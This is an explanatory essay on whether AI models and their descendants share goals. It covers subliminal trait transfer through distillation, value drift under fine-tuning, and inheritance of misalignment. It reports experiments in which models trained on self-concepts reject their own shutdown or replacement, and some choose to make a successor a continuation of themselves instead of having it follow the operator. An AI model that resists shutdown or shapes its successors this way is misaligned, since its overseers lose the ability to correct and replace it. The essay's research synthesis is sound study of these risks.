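Hubinger answered that he expected AI systems to be much more alike than humans, and fine-tuning to make only a limited difference. He argued that once a model is general enough to do every job its users need, fine-tuning or a prompt only selects which job it does, and should not change its ultimate goal. Shah asked whether this was already true of GPT-3. Hubinger thought it would apply to models that pursue a fairly coherent goal of their own, but said he was quite uncertain.

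They also disagreed about how well people would learn from mistakes. Shah thought that if people corrected problems as they appeared, later systems would be aligned differently from earlier ones. Hubinger expected many organizations to copy one another's methods even after those methods had caused problems.

Part of this disagreement comes from comparing different things. Shah is right that two humans have more in common than GPT-3 and AlphaFold, but a million copies of one model have more in common than any two humans. General assistants now look more like what Hubinger described, because the same weights can write code, translate and give advice without separate fine-tuning for each task.

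### When identical models conflict

Shah also pointed out that even identical systems can conflict if they have indexical preferences, meaning preferences about oneself. Two copies that both want the world to contain more paperclips can work together, but if each wants to keep running and there is room for only one, they become rivals. Both have the goal "I keep running", but "I" refers to a different process in each. Many human drives are also indexical. People compete for status, for example, because each wants it for themselves. Hubinger agreed that AI systems would probably have some indexical preferences, at least on behalf of their users, but expected copies to cooperate well anyway.

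Whether copies would compete may depend on what a model treats as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the currently running process. The statements expressed no wishes or values. They then described a plan to shut the model down and give its work to either an identical model or one from an unrelated series.

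| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical deployment itself | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with their running process usually rejected even an identical replacement, so they are the most likely to come into conflict with their own copies. But the models only chose between options in imagined situations, and the researchers used only one random seed.

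Hao and Ho also asked what the models would do with a more capable successor they had developed for a human operator. Models without the special training chose to make the successor follow the operator 96 percent of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves 43 to 48 percent of the time. This supports Hubinger's concern that a model could deliberately shape its successors, although models without the special training rarely chose to.

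### Subliminal learning

A model might also pass on traits without intending to. Developers often use distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

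Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in five steps:

1. Instruct a teacher to love a particular animal.
2. Have it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times.
3. Discard any answer that contains more than correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, which never received the instruction, on these numbers.
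5. Ask this student for its favorite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student whose teacher had no special instruction.

The experiments covered politicians and actors as well as animals, with five seeds for each. The largest effects were in Qwen2.5-7B. About 0.06 percent of the control student's answers named Donald Trump, compared with about 78 percent for the student whose teacher had instructions to love him. The teachers' number sequences looked ordinary, and a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences did barely better than chance.

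The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B, even though each student started from the same model as its teacher. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. Starting from the same weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a student will pick up its teacher's preference.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, learning from the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's own weights (summarized in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

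The reasoning is short if the student minimizes squared error. Suppose that training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount *t*. Its outputs on some unrelated data then change by about *Jt*, where *J* holds the slope of each output with respect to each weight. The student, which still has the original weights, takes a small step to reduce the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. This shifts its weights by

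*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* *t*

where *η* is a small positive number and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of the two shifts is

*s* · *t* = *η* |*Jt*|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the unrelated data are. The result does not establish how far the student will move. It also fails if the student starts with different weights from the teacher, because part of the gap then has nothing to do with the teacher's training.

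The toy network, which adds up its two weighted inputs, can show both cases. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for a question about the teacher's trait, and 1 and 1 for the unrelated data. The students train only on the unrelated data.

| | Teacher | Student with the same start | Student with a different start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 4 |
| Final weights | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | −0.5 and 3.5 |
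| Output on unrelated data | 2, then 3 | 2, then 3 | 4, then 3 |
| Answer to the trait question | 1, then 2 | 1, then 1.5 | 0, then −0.5 |

Both students learn to match the teacher perfectly on the unrelated data. The student that started out the same as the teacher also moves halfway to the teacher's answer about the trait, while the other moves further away from it.

### Transfer between different models

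Several experiments confirm that transfer is much weaker, or absent, between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. The teacher was good at counting letters, but the student trained only on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27 to 60 percent when the two had the same base, and did not improve when their bases differed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student learned from the same million number sequences, written by a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent.

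Tang and colleagues separated the effects of starting weights, data and architecture in small models. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, then measured the gain in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
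| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, so identical starting weights are not necessary. In OLMo models, changing the starting weights mattered no more than changing the training text. Part of the signal seems to be how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only these frequencies. This kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

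A different kind of distillation works better across models. The student writes text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. This passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students did not consistently learn more from teachers with the same base. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, so a weaker model can influence a stronger one. This transfer is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when the text contains no animals. When the researchers removed these names from one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost none of the effect remained.

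The cause of the original effect is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it in its title to LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights. Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, though Cloud and colleagues also studied the transfer of misalignment, which is closer to Hubinger's concern that models could inherit a wrong goal.

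### What fine-tuning preserves

Hubinger and Shah disagreed about whether fine-tuning would leave a model's goals in place. Evidence from reward models, which developers usually make by fine-tuning a language model, gives Hubinger some support. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored thousands of single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about personal achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

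The same difference appeared in the pretrained models. It also persisted when the team trained new reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants, the Llama model leaned more toward "freedom" and the Gemma model more toward "love", and the gap generally grew with model size. So each family kept its inherited preference through fine-tuning. Two companies that fine-tune reward models from different bases on the same human judgments may still reward somewhat different things.

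Other evidence favors Shah. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two popular sets of instructions and answers, then asked for their views on subjects such as immigration. Training one small Llama model on the first set increased its neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training the same original model on the second set instead increased them by only 1 point, but increased its support for immigration by 15. The researchers think the first set encouraged neutrality because its answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to be neutral. If so, a Llama model could pick up a habit from another company's model through its training data.

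Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed these views less, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues deliberately made the values differ, this training could change the model's views too. The models had no assistant training at the start, so they may have had few settled values for fine-tuning to preserve.

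Further training can weaken a model's existing alignment. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment as models learned new tasks. Learning from example answers caused the largest changes, often in safety and factual accuracy, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers caused much smaller changes. Hubinger's claim is therefore more plausible for some kinds of fine-tuning than for others.

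### Drift over many generations

Even if each round of training changes a model only slightly, many rounds could change it a lot. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models became progressively less safe over successive rounds of training on data they had generated. A model can also drift without any change to its weights. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that adapted in this way completed more tasks than agents that stayed the same, but had safety failures in 32 percent of attempts, compared with 24 percent for the others.

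Drift makes descendants less like their ancestor, but not always less like one another. To see why, suppose that two lines of models descend from one ancestor, whose departure from the intended goal has an average squared length *A*. Each generation adds a random change with average squared length *S*. It also adds a change that is the same in both lines, perhaps because both developers use the same flawed grader, with squared length *C*. If these changes are independent of one another and of the ancestor's departure, the expected similarity after *n* generations is

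(*A* + *n*²*C*) / (*A* + *n*²*C* + *nS*)

The common changes always point the same way, so their squared length grows with *n*², while the random ones partly cancel and grow only with *n*. With *A* = 8 and *S* = 1, the results are as follows:

| Generations | Random changes only (*C* = 0) | With a common change (*C* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

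Random drift steadily makes the two lines less alike, but a small shared pressure eventually makes them more alike again, although by then both are far from the ancestor.

Public models show signs of common pressures. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the ancestry of models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, which then held 1.86 million models. Two fine-tunes of one model tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. For example, developers often turn multilingual models into English-only ones. But the study compared the models' descriptions, such as their licenses and languages, so it doesn't show that their behavior converged.

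Training on the previous generation's output adds a special kind of drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to genetic drift, in which rare gene variants disappear from a small population by chance. Suppose a model has two ways of answering a question and uses one of them 90 percent of the time. If each generation learns only from a random sample of the last one's answers, one of the two will eventually disappear. In the simplest model, the common answer survives with a probability of 90 percent, so two separate lines end up with the same answer with a probability of

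0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If the two answers start out equally common, this falls to 0.5. So separate lines should tend to share an ancestor's strong habits but diverge on its weak ones. Fresh human data slow the loss of diversity. In Gilestro's model, ten real examples per generation preserve about 95 percent of the original diversity, even if model-written examples vastly outnumber them.

Some traits may resist drift. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from four companies repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. All six wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts, and these values persisted even in a GPT-4o run of 101 rounds. The models differed more in when they stopped. Two Claude models chose to stop in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11 percent. However, the models' weights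 never changed, and the experiment measured only the values stated in the prompts, not whether the models acted on them.

Small changes can also be hard to distinguish from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. In a sample of 1,000 answers from each version, that would be a rise from 4 bad answers to 9. Two models with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

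### How current models are related

A new model can inherit from an older one in several ways:

| How developers make the new model | What it can inherit |
|---|---|
| Copy | All the weights |
| Fine-tune | Starting weights, which training then changes |
| Merge | A combination of several models' weights |
| Distillation | Habits that the teacher's text or probabilities reveal |
| New pretraining run | No weights, but perhaps the training recipe and text that older models wrote |

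Gilestro reports that Hugging Face had more than three million models by 2026, and that most of them were fine-tunes, distillations or merges of a few originals. Networks generally don't have to combine their weights the way parents combine their genes, but merging is a partial exception. In Gilestro's experiments, merged language models could outperform all their parents, but merging failed when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, much as animals that are too different can't produce viable offspring.

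Open weights can therefore make products from different companies closely related. If two companies fine-tune the same open model, both versions start with everything that model learned, including any wrong goals. In the earlier sum, they share the original's *b*, *d* and *r*, and differ only in what the companies add. Counting them as models from separate developers would overstate how much independent evidence they provide.

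A new pretraining run starts from random weights, so the resulting model inherits no weights from earlier models. Older models can still influence it indirectly, because they often write or grade its training examples. According to Gilestro, models generated over 98 percent of the alignment training data in some documented cases. Successive releases from one company show some continuity. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that values became more tightly clustered in later GPT, Qwen and Llama models, although they also shifted between releases. The earliest GPT model in the comparison, GPT-2, was not trained as an assistant, so part of this trend probably comes from later models having assistant training.

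Distillation can pass traits between different companies' models even when the models share no weights. A student that learns from another company's model can copy habits that are visible in the text, as the Llama model copied GPT-3.5's neutrality. Hidden traits are less likely to pass between different base models through text alone, but training the student on the teacher's output probabilities may transfer them. According to Evans's account in Qureshi, an unwanted trait may appear in one student but not in another, or stay hidden until something triggers it. A developer who tests one descendant of a misaligned teacher and finds nothing wrong therefore can't assume that the others are safe.
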